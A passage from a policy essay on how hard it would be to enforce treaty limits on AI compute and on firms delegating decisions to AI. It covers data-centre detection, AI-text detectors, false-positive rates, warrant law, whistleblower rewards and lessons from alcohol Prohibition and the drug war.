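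Epoch expects its search to miss many sites below 100 MW, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Clymer's classifier succeeded at a tenth of that size, but it only had to recognise a data centre in an image, while Epoch has to work out where to look. An enforcer with legal powers could demand addresses from known owners, which would quickly reveal many of the sites Epoch misses. It would still have to find sites whose owners lie or are unknown to it.

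### The limits in draft agreements

Draft agreements set two kinds of limits. One is on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The other is on the speed of the hardware in one place, which can be converted into H100-equivalents because an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the standard precision.

Four of the eight proposals specify limits. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, they are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The table converts the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

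| Draft | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | About 100 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | About 1,000 H100-equivalents |

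The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. All three limits on hardware are well below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellites can reliably detect a facility. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no method for finding hidden facilities.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to prevent anyone from building AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft agreement would let owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring and require larger clusters to be kept in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$, which the draft bans. A hidden site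 with 100,000 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ in under three hours.

To stop people from linking small clusters, the draft counts machines as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that 25 gigabits per second is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the links between AI machines. The website If Anyone Builds It suggests a stricter limit of perhaps eight unmonitored H100s per person.

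Sixteen H100-equivalents is about a millionth of the world's stock, which exceeded 15 million in January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters become quite difficult to find at some size below 100 H100-equivalents. In the main text of their draft, they give governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix they expect those between 16 and 100 to take two years.

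The appendix also rates how well each method would work at each cluster size. It rates satellites as being of some use down to 1,000 H100-equivalents and of no use at 100. Within a country, the methods it rates as very useful for clusters of 16 are compulsory reporting, buying or storing people's chips, monitoring the black market, and sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. Finding small clusters would therefore rely largely on ordinary police work, including the use of informers and undercover officers.

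### Why the limits keep falling

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, on average. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The result depends heavily on the rate. After four years, the job would need 625 chips if the yearly reduction were twofold, and 16 if it were fivefold.

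Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is roughly two years' progress at the average rate. An enforcer could gradually lower its limit to match a steady trend, but a jump could make thousands of small sites dangerous before anyone had registered them.

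As hardware improves, each unit of computing power leaves fewer physical signs. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska that now has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. Epoch projects that it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 to 0.44 kilowatts. If both trends held, a job that needs 10 MW today would need about 0.4 MW in two years, far too little for satellites to detect reliably.

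To slow this, the draft treaty bans both large training runs and research into more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But the enforcer then has to watch researchers as well as buildings, through interviews, informants and intelligence work. If the research continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

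### Permitted chips and forbidden work

Even a complete register of chips would do little to enforce a limit on delegation, because neither the courier company nor the ministry needs to hide any hardware. The company's scoring software could run on an ordinary laptop. If the company used a large language model instead, it would probably rent time on a chip in a declared data centre. The ministry could do the same.

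Ownership records would not lead an inspector to them either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, so the register would list a cloud company two steps removed from the courier company. An inspector could tell from the building's size and power use how much work its chips could do, but not for whom or for what purpose.

The draft treaty provides for checks on what monitored chips are doing, but mainly to distinguish training a new model from inference, which means running an existing one. Delegation is inference, which the draft allows. Scher and Thiergart favour a technical safeguard that limits how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, leaving enough for a model's text answers but too little for training across many sites. This limit would not stop a model from sending out dismissal letters, since they are also text.

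Scher and colleagues say that controlling inference would require more invasive measures, which they hope to avoid by stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. They also think it infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are already public. Under their draft, a company with 15 H100s could run such a model without declaring anything. To learn whether the company was using the model to dismiss people, an enforcer would have to examine the company's decisions rather than its chips.

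## Finding unsanctioned automation inside firms and households

An inspector has to look at how the courier company works to find out whether it lets software dismiss its drivers, because inspecting its chips won't show this. Six kinds of evidence could help, but all of them also expose other information, and a determined violator can get around each one.

| Evidence | What an inspector can learn | What else comes to light | How a violator can defeat it |
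|---|---|---|---|
| Account and network logs | Which AI services staff use, when and how much | Private conversations, trade secrets | Personal accounts, or a model on the company's own machine |
| Software on work devices | Which AI agents are running | When each employee works, and with which tools | Personal laptops, or control over the device |
| Output compared with staff numbers | That employees can't be doing all the work | Sales, payroll, suppliers | Splitting the firm, or outsourcing on paper |
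| Decision times | That nobody could have read the file | A minute-by-minute record of each reviewer's day | Software that waits before it answers |
| Style of texts | That a language model probably worked on the wording | Letters to customers and staff | Rewriting tools |
| Staff testimony | Who really makes the decisions | Whatever else the witness mentions | Having few staff, or loyal ones |

Output is the cheapest to check, since tax offices already hold figures on sales and payroll. If a refund takes a person five minutes, one full-time employee can handle about 18,000 a year, so a retailer's three support staff could not settle 400,000 themselves. But a foreign call centre or older software with fixed rules would explain the figures just as well as unsanctioned AI. Decision times can also mislead. A manager who carefully studies 50 files all morning and then approves them together would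 show the same approval times as one who read none of them.

### What employees hide from their employers

Firms often can't meet a duty to declare AI systems because they don't know about them. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite the survey's findings that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and that 61% had avoided revealing their use. Employees who used AI at work relied more on free public tools (70%) than on tools from their employer (42%), so the employer's account logs would miss much of this use.

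The true figures may be higher, because people seem to understate their AI use even in surveys. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. The students reported far less for themselves. KQED puts the gap at about 30 points and notes that students may also overestimate their peers' use.

Some evidence suggests that concealment is falling. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,037 working Americans for WalkMe, a software vendor, the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more open about using AI, or they may now consider its work their own and so no longer report passing it off.

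Banning AI doesn't end its use. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of the eight participants whose employers banned generative AI admitted using it in secret. Three participants used it on their personal laptops. One participant who managed others had "turned a blind eye" to such use.

Deliberate concealment by workers is the most worrying problem for an enforcer. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work. Many workers made sure that a text still sounded like them or that they could stand behind its facts, but few worried about giving a false impression of how much work they had put in. Where that subject came up, workers created or allowed the false impression in 82% of cases and resisted it in under 6%. These percentages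 are rough, because the participants were crowdworkers and a language model did most of the classifying. Still, a rule that requires human judgement governs how much attention a person gives to a decision, and these workers were very ready to fake that.

A firm could therefore declare in good faith that it doesn't delegate and be wrong. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) argues that hidden use leaves organisations unable to understand how much their staff rely on AI. If the enforcer punishes firms even for honest mistakes, firms will watch their employees more closely, and would then be doing a good deal of workplace surveillance on the state's behalf.

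### Searching work devices for agents

Network logs are a poor way to find agents. An inspector sees an encrypted connection to some service but not which program opened it, and a model that runs on the company's own machine makes no outside connection. Software on the device can do better. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free program for Windows laptops, to find agents that an employer has not approved.

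The main difficulty in detecting AI agents is the "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that behaves like an agent. An administrator's script, for example, may also keep contacting a remote service and run commands on the machine, and it differs from an agent only in which service it contacts. Agent Detector therefore doesn't read what anyone writes, but looks for programs that both contact a known AI service and run commands, and for the settings files and other traces that agents leave behind.

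Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 imitation agents and 9 harmless programs. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless programs, while two simpler rules that considered only behaviour each flagged four of them. They acknowledge that the result is flattering, partly because they scanned seconds after each agent started. When they scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked in bursts, Agent Detector caught it 15 times. At that rate, eight independent hourly scans would have a 98% chance of catching an agent that worked all day, but one that ran for a minute each night would usually escape. Some AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and Agent Detector could identify connections to those services for five minutes at most.

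The larger problem, which better scanning would not fix, is that Canale and Soulis designed the program for employers whose staff mean well. They concede that a determined user with administrator rights over the machine can evade it. A company that is itself the violator has those rights on every machine it owns. It could also run the agent entirely in the cloud and leave no trace on any laptop. Even a successful scan would show only that an agent was running, and an inspector would still have to find out whether it was dismissing drivers or correcting spreadsheets.

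Scans also intrude on employees, even without reading their messages, because hourly records of which tools are active form a timeline of each person's day. French law forbids employers to collect personal information about employees with a device they haven't been told about beforehand, and firms with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before they start monitoring.

### Who wrote the letter

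Software can now recognise AI-written text very accurately under favourable conditions. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. A weaker open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages that almost certainly contained no AI text, but it caught only 71% of AI text in languages other than English.

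Detectors miss more AI-written text when someone tries to disguise it. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors, which caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author's style from five samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. A company could easily supply its old letters as samples.

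Studies disagree about whether detectors can catch AI text that a tool has rewritten to disguise it. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked well on text from one such tool, StealthGPT. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram and a second detector, GPTZero, missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts rewritten with a different tool, Undetectable AI. The studies used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of text, so they may both be right, but a violator needs only one tool that works to evade detection.

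Karr and colleagues also had a language model polish abstracts that people had already written. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, although neither had flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. An author who accepted some help with the wording was therefore far more likely to be flagged than one who had the AI write everything and then disguised it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports the same difficulty in academic peer review. A limit on delegation would presumably let a manager decide on a dismissal and then ask an AI to tidy up the letter, so an inspector who relied on a detector would accuse managers who had followed the rule.

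Testing many letters from each firm makes false accusations more likely. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false-positive rates rose when researchers judged applicants on several essays instead of one. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human letters, and an inspector tests 100 letters from each firm, 39% of firms that never use AI will have at least one letter flagged. The inspector would therefore have to judge each firm by the share of its letters that are flagged. The rule concerns who decided to send a letter, and even a perfect detector would show only who wrote it.

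### Why better compliance means more false accusations

Suppose an enforcer screens 6 million firms with a test that flags 90% of violators and 2% of compliant firms.

| | If 5% of firms violate | If 0.5% of firms violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Violators flagged | 270,000 | 27,000 |
| Compliant firms flagged | 114,000 | 119,400 |
| Share of flags that are false | 30% | 82% |

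In general, if $v$ is the share of firms that violate, $d$ the share of violators that the test flags, and $f$ the share of compliant firms that it flags, then the share of flags that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-v)}{f(1-v)+dv}.$$

The number of wrongly flagged firms hardly changes between the two columns, but their share of all flagged firms rises because there are fewer violators to find. If an enforcer cut violations tenfold, most of the firms it accused would be innocent, and it could easily lose public support.

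If 0.5% of firms violate the limits, keeping false flags to 10% of all flags would require a test that wrongly flags only about one compliant firm in 2,000. The best text detectors may be that accurate on ordinary human prose, but no test for delegation itself has a comparable record.

The enforcer could instead check every flagged firm a second time. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, only 9% of the firms that failed both would be innocent. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a firm that outsources its customer support would have both unusual output and unusual decision times. A second test would also clear some violators that the first had caught. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled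 as AI-written. The enforcer would also be taking a closer look at 146,400 firms, about four in five of them innocent.

### Paying insiders to talk

Whistleblowing is the least intrusive source of information, because a staff member can explain who makes the decisions without the state collecting records on everyone else. It is also the most likely to expose the ministry in the earlier example, where an official may well know that nobody worked through the text the minister signed.

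American financial regulators have long paid for such information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 fiscal year (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026) and more than $255 million to 47 people the year before (National Law Review, 2024). The Internal Revenue Service, by its own count (2026), has recovered more than $8 billion with whistleblowers' help since 2007 and paid them over $1.4 billion.

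These totals show that insiders can uncover a lot of wrongdoing, but not how much of it the agencies would have found anyway. They also don't reflect how much work goes into sorting tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people.

Whistleblowers take a considerable risk. American securities law lets those who suffer retaliation sue to get their jobs back and to recover double their lost pay. Even so, the SEC reports that some members of a group that shared about $12 million had suffered hardship for coming forward. Another whistleblower saved the agency a lot of work but received nothing, because the agency had not collected any money by the time of its final order.

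Copying this system for AI delegation would require much larger penalties or a different way of setting rewards. California's SB 947 carries a penalty of $500 per violation, so even a 30% share would be $150, which is hardly enough to risk a job for. A courier company would have to commit more than 2,000 violations before its case passed the SEC's $1 million threshold. A fixed bounty would give insiders a stronger reason to report violations, but it would also attract more baseless tips.

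The more thoroughly a firm automates, the fewer insiders remain to report it, and money can't solve that shortage. The retailer with automated refunds has one employee in its support department, who reads a weekly summary and might be the next to lose their job. In a one-person firm the only insider is the violator, and most American businesses have no employees. In a household, the state would have to persuade relatives to inform on one another. Customers and job applicants could complain, but they seldom know that software made the decision, as under New York's Local Law 144.

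### Getting a warrant

Without an insider, the inspector needs access to the premises or the records. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and three Supreme Court cases suggest what an enforcer could do.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Supreme Court took his side but made such warrants fairly easy to get. The city didn't need to suspect a violation in a particular home as long as it chose areas by reasonable standards, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. A companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, extended the warrant requirement to business premises. An enforcer could probably get warrants on this basis to inspect every courier company with more than 50 drivers once every three years.

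In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city law that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. The law was invalid because hotel owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced punishment. A courier company could insist on the same opportunity before handing over its decision logs. The police can guard a paper register during the delay, but a company can alter an electronic log unless the enforcer has already secured a copy. The court allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, but a rule for the entire economy would hardly qualify, because the court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards.

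An enforcer might try to bypass the firm by asking its AI provider for the account logs. Under older rulings, people largely lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the Supreme Court held that investigators had needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. The majority called its decision narrow and did not extend it to ordinary business records, so a firm's monthly bill from an AI provider is probably easier to obtain than its employees' conversations with the AI.

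Those conversations are arguably at least as revealing as location records. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* describes a March 2026 survey in which half of the employed Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it mainly for personal matters. An AI system could read their logs faster than an inspector, but it would still be reading about their private lives. Searching everyone's accounts for signs of delegation would come close to the universal monitoring that Bostrom has discussed and would be hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*.

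False positives affect warrants too. To search a particular firm on suspicion, the enforcer would need probable cause, which American courts have declined to define as a percentage. A flagged firm in the illustration above has a 70% chance of being a violator if 5% of firms violate, but only an 18% chance if 0.5% do. A judge could reasonably grant a warrant in the first case and refuse it in the second, so better compliance would weaken the enforcer's grounds for searching.

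European competition law gives inspectors more freedom than the American ruling in *Patel* does. The European Commission can order a search of business premises without a judge's approval and fine companies that refuse. The CJEU accepted this in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) because companies can challenge the inspection in court afterwards. It still annulled two of the three inspection decisions against the railway company, because before the first search the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion that the order for that search didn't cover. Reviewing searches afterwards preserves surprise, which matters if a company can delete its logs in seconds. To search private homes, though, the Commission first needs a national judge's permission. A sole trader who runs an automated business from home therefore has more protection than a company with an office, even if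 software lets both do the same amount of work.

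## What policing private conduct achieved: alcohol prohibition and the drug war

The United States has twice tried to police private conduct on roughly the scale that a limit on AI delegation would need, first with alcohol and then with drugs. National Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks, and the Volstead Act, which put the ban into effect, applied it to any drink with 0.5% alcohol or more. Drinking itself stayed legal, and people could keep alcohol at home for themselves and their guests. Enforcers therefore pursued suppliers, hoping to cut off drinkers' access to alcohol.

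### How much less Americans drank

Illegal alcohol sales went unrecorded during Prohibition, so economists have had to infer consumption from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses statistics on mortality, mental health and crime. It estimates that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years.

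Prohibition may have caused little of the part of the fall that lasted. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) examines deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes. The death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. However, it had been falling since 1908, fell fastest between 1917 and 1919, and had almost reached its low point before the ban took effect. Writers who compared 1915 with 1925 attributed a fall of almost 50% to Prohibition, but most of that fall came before the ban.

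To separate the ban from what came before it, Dills and Miron fitted a model that can be simplified to

$$c_t = \rho c_{t-1} + \theta P_t + \text{other factors}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the death rate in year $t$, $P_t$ is 1 during Prohibition and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the ban's effect in a single year. They estimated $\rho$ at about 0.87, so half of any drop would remain five years later. Much of the low rate in the 1920s was therefore left over from 1919. They simulated the death rate without the ban and concluded that Prohibition had reduced it by 10–20%. That figure is rough, because different versions of the model gave estimates from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase.

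Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, found that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much because bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations. He found some support in the data for the last explanation. Dills and Miron point out that if alcohol prices had risen by about 500%, as is commonly estimated, cirrhosis should have fallen to almost nothing. The price comparisons behind that estimate also ignored general inflation of about 75%.

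Dills, Jacobson and Miron (2005) used arrests for drunkenness in up to 599 cities to estimate how Prohibition affected drinking. Two campaign groups, one for Prohibition and one against it, had collected the figures from police departments, and their numbers mostly agreed. After allowing for taxes, incomes and the age of the population, the researchers found that Prohibition reduced arrests by 20–30% in 1920–22 and had roughly no effect in 1923–25. But arrests also depend on the police, who may have ignored drunks to make the ban look successful or charged them with liquor offences instead.

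These estimates differ mainly because they rest on different comparisons. Miron and Zwiebel compared drinking before and during Prohibition. The later papers estimated how much Americans would have drunk in the 1920s without it, which depends on how they adjusted for the war, lower immigration and higher taxes. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* suggests that the economy also affected drinking, which rebounded partly because people could afford illegal liquor again after the recession of 1920–21. Cirrhosis is also a better measure of heavy drinking than of moderate drinking, so it could miss a larger change among light drinkers.

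Alcohol consumption after repeal can be read in two ways. Miron and Zwiebel found that it was virtually the same just after Prohibition as in its later years, which suggests that the ban had stopped holding drinking down. The historian Jack Blocker takes the low level after repeal as a sign that Prohibition succeeded. His *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006) argues that the usual story of failure has a flimsy historical basis and that Prohibition changed drinking habits for decades. The Great Depression could also have kept drinking down, since fewer people had money to spend on alcohol.

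*From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991) offers a third explanation, that the licensing rules of the 1930s limited drinking almost as well as the ban had. Consumption did not return to its 1915 level until the end of the 1960s. Australia also reduced drinking and cirrhosis by regulating sales, without a ban.

Prohibition probably saved some lives. After its repeal in 1933, counties could decide whether to allow alcohol sales. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, in a column that Naked Capitalism republished as *Legalise It*, attribute 4,493 extra infant deaths a year to repeal. Infant mortality rose about as much in dry counties next to wet ones as in the wet counties, probably because people crossed the border to drink. If a country limited AI delegation while its neighbours did not, its limits would be even easier to evade, since its firms could buy the work online from abroad.

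For an AI agreement, the rebound is more worrying than the disputed size of the total effect. An inspector reporting in 1921, before drinking rebounded, would have called Prohibition a great success. In the earlier toy example, compliant firms do worse than they would with no agreement once more than half of all firms delegate. If 60–70% of firms ended up delegating despite a limit, they would exceed that threshold.

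### What enforcement cost

The federal Prohibition force was small and badly run. The Wickersham Commission, which President Herbert Hoover set up in 1929 to study law enforcement, counted 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930. They policed nearly 19,000 miles of borders and coastline alongside the customs service and the Coast Guard, which did not readily cooperate with them. Agents received no special training until 1927. That year, 59% of those who took a civil service examination failed it. On average, about 40% of enforcement posts changed hands each year.

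The first federal agents were arrested for liquor corruption within about a month of the start of Prohibition, according to the Digital Public Library of America. By June 1930, the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for causes such as bribery, extortion and theft, or about one for every eleven appointments. The commission warned that these were only the cases that came to light. But some offices were much better than others. Wyoming Almanac's *Federal Prohibition Enforcement in Wyoming* describes competent and honest investigators who relied heavily on informants, faced a hostile public and knew that some local officials were colluding with the distillers.

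Enforcement became more expensive and harsher during the 1920s. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such bans, reports that the Prohibition Bureau's annual budget rose from $4.4 million to $13.4 million over the decade. In March 1929 Congress raised the maximum penalty for a first offence of making or selling alcohol from six months in prison and a $1,000 fine to five years and $10,000. Half of the prisoners who entered federal prisons in 1930 had broken Prohibition laws. Yet by Levine and Reinarman's figures, consumption rose slightly between 1925 and 1930, from 1.4 to 1.5 gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over. Tougher enforcement might have kept drinking from rising further, but there is little sign that it reduced consumption.

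The courts also gave the police new powers. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed officers to search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause to believe it carried illegal liquor. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), it allowed wiretapping without a warrant. Federal agents had spent months listening to the telephone calls of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle, through wires attached outside the suspects' property. The court held by five votes to four that this was not a search, because nobody had entered the premises or taken anything. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in dissent that the government would soon have subtler ways of invading privacy.

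Both rulings remained in force after Prohibition ended. Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, but the Supreme Court did not overrule *Olmstead* until *Katz v. United States* in 1967, 34 years after repeal. The rule on car searches still stands, and the police have used it widely to search for drugs. If courts let an enforcer read AI account logs to protect an agreement, the enforcer could likewise keep that power after the agreement collapsed.

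This kind of inheritance is central to *The War on Alcohol* (2015), in which the Harvard historian Lisa McGirr argues that Prohibition did much to create the modern American state. The Washington Free Beacon summarises her claim as the birth of big government, as federal agencies took on new police powers to enforce the ban. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, Hoover built a penal apparatus to fight the crime that Prohibition had caused, and the later federal wars on crime, drugs and terror inherited from it. Ordinary citizens also helped with enforcement, and McGirr examines community policing as well as federal agents, according to a review for the Society for US Intellectual History.

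Blocker, writing nine years before McGirr's book, also calls the agents zealous, but he says their zeal made people more concerned about individual rights and that Prohibition forced federal courts to supervise government agencies. A reviewer on Portside recommended McGirr's book to anyone interested in drug policy, but called it tendentious and objected that Prohibition had not failed as a health measure. McGirr seems right about the legal powers, given how long *Olmstead* and *Carroll* lasted. Her claim about the size of the state is weaker, since the Prohibition service never had more than about 4,400 employees at the end of any year up to 1930. The two historians' views are compatible, because new powers can provoke new safeguards, although the constitutional safeguard against wiretapping came almost four decades after *Olmstead*.

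### More arrests and cheaper drugs

The drug war has used far more force than Prohibition did, and for much longer. The FBI estimates that American police made about 580,000 drug arrests in 1980 and almost 1.9 million in 2006. The Sentencing Project, which campaigns against mass imprisonment, counts about 41,000 people in prison or jail for drug offences in 1980 and more than 400,000 in 2019. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) estimates that a dealer's risk of incarceration rose at least fivefold.

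Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor note in *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?* that cocaine and heroin prices fell substantially during a period of massive increases in enforcement. Enforcement is supposed to raise prices, because dealers should demand more money when they face a greater risk of prison or of losing their stock. Higher prices should then put some buyers off.

Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed studies of how enforcement affects drug prices. They concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above those in a legal market, but found little evidence that making arrest, imprisonment or seizure more likely raises them further, even at the level of the trade that the police target. There were few studies, and all had substantial problems.

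A simplified calculation shows why seizures can have little effect on the price of drugs. Suppose a trafficker pays $2,000 for a kilogram of cocaine near its source, and users pay $100,000 for it. If the police seize 20% of shipments, the trafficker must buy 1.25 kilograms to deliver one, which costs $2,500. If they seize 40%, the cost rises to about $3,300, which adds less than 1% to the final price. Aziani (2026) summarises older research that also found that seizures matter little in the countries where people use the drug. Closing a firm's AI account would similarly have little effect if the firm could open another for $20 a month and save a clerk's salary.

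In *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, a commentary on Pollack and Reuter, the economist Daniel Mejia (2014) raises two difficulties. The first is that researchers rarely find changes in enforcement that happen for reasons unrelated to the market. Governments may crack down because a drug is becoming cheap and common, which would make enforcement look useless even if it helped. He also points to growing evidence that crackdowns cause more violence. That would make sense if crackdowns raised prices, because users who kept buying would give gangs more money to fight over, but it is harder to explain if prices don't move.

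The distinction between having a ban and enforcing it harder also applies to AI. Most large firms would probably stop openly delegating a task to AI once that became illegal, as breweries stopped selling beer. Extra inspections and heavier penalties would then fall mostly on those who had already decided to break the law, and drug enforcement gives little reason to think these measures would achieve much. A later section discusses whether a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a harsher punishment.

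The police also gained a financial interest in the drug war. Under civil forfeiture, the government brings a case against property that it links to a crime, and it can often keep the property without convicting the owner. A 1984 federal law let law enforcement agencies keep the proceeds and share them with local police. Indiana tried to take a $42,000 Land Rover from a man whose drug offence carried a maximum fine of $10,000. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to the states as well as the federal government. An agency enforcing limits on AI delegation would have a similar reason to pursue rich companies over those doing the most harm if it were funded by the fines it collected.

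Enforcement has also been unequal. The American Civil Liberties Union found in *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana in 2018, although the two groups used it at similar rates. A 1986 federal law set the same five-year minimum sentence for selling 5 grams of crack cocaine as for selling 500 grams of powder cocaine. Most people convicted of crack offences were Black. In 2010, Congress reduced the ratio from 100:1 to 18:1.

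Prohibition had a similar problem with class. The Wickersham Commission, quoted by Levine and Reinarman, observed that home searches seemed to bear more heavily on people of moderate means than on the wealthy. When millions of people break a law, the police can't pursue them all, and they tend to choose those who are easiest to catch. Under limits on AI delegation, these would probably be small firms that keep poor records and can't afford lawyers, even though a ministry or a large employer does more damage.

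### Stronger drink and leaner software

Suppliers respond to enforcement by changing their methods. Mejia describes coca growers who spray molasses on their plants to keep weedkiller out, and traffickers who alter the cocaine molecule to get past standard tests. Others have used catapults to throw sacks of drugs over the US-Mexico border. He thinks one of the clearest side effects of tougher enforcement is that the people it targets innovate faster.

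Exemptions also attract business. The Volstead Act allowed alcohol for medicine and religious services, and the Cato Institute reports that sales of liquor by physicians and hospitals doubled between 1923 and 1931. Grape growers sold a legal concentrate that customers could ferment into wine at home. If an AI agreement exempted medical uses or very small firms, enforcers should expect a lot of delegation to move to whichever exemption was easiest to claim.

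Illegal products also tend to become stronger, a pattern some writers call the "iron law" of prohibition. Stronger products are less bulky, so the same amount of the drug is cheaper to hide. If it costs $s$ to smuggle a litre of any drink, it costs $s/0.05 = 20s$ to smuggle a litre of pure alcohol as beer at 5% strength, but only $s/0.4 = 2.5s$ as whiskey at 40%. Beer prices rose by more than 700% during Prohibition and spirits by 270%, according to the Cato Institute. Those figures share the weaknesses of the other price data, but the larger rise for beer fits this explanation.

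Levine and Reinarman's figures show the shift, in gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over.

| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Spirits made up a third of the alcohol Americans drank in 1915 and 60% in 1930, and their share fell again after repeal. The share rose mostly because people drank less beer, as they drank only slightly more spirits. The iron law of prohibition is therefore a better explanation of what Americans drank than of how much.

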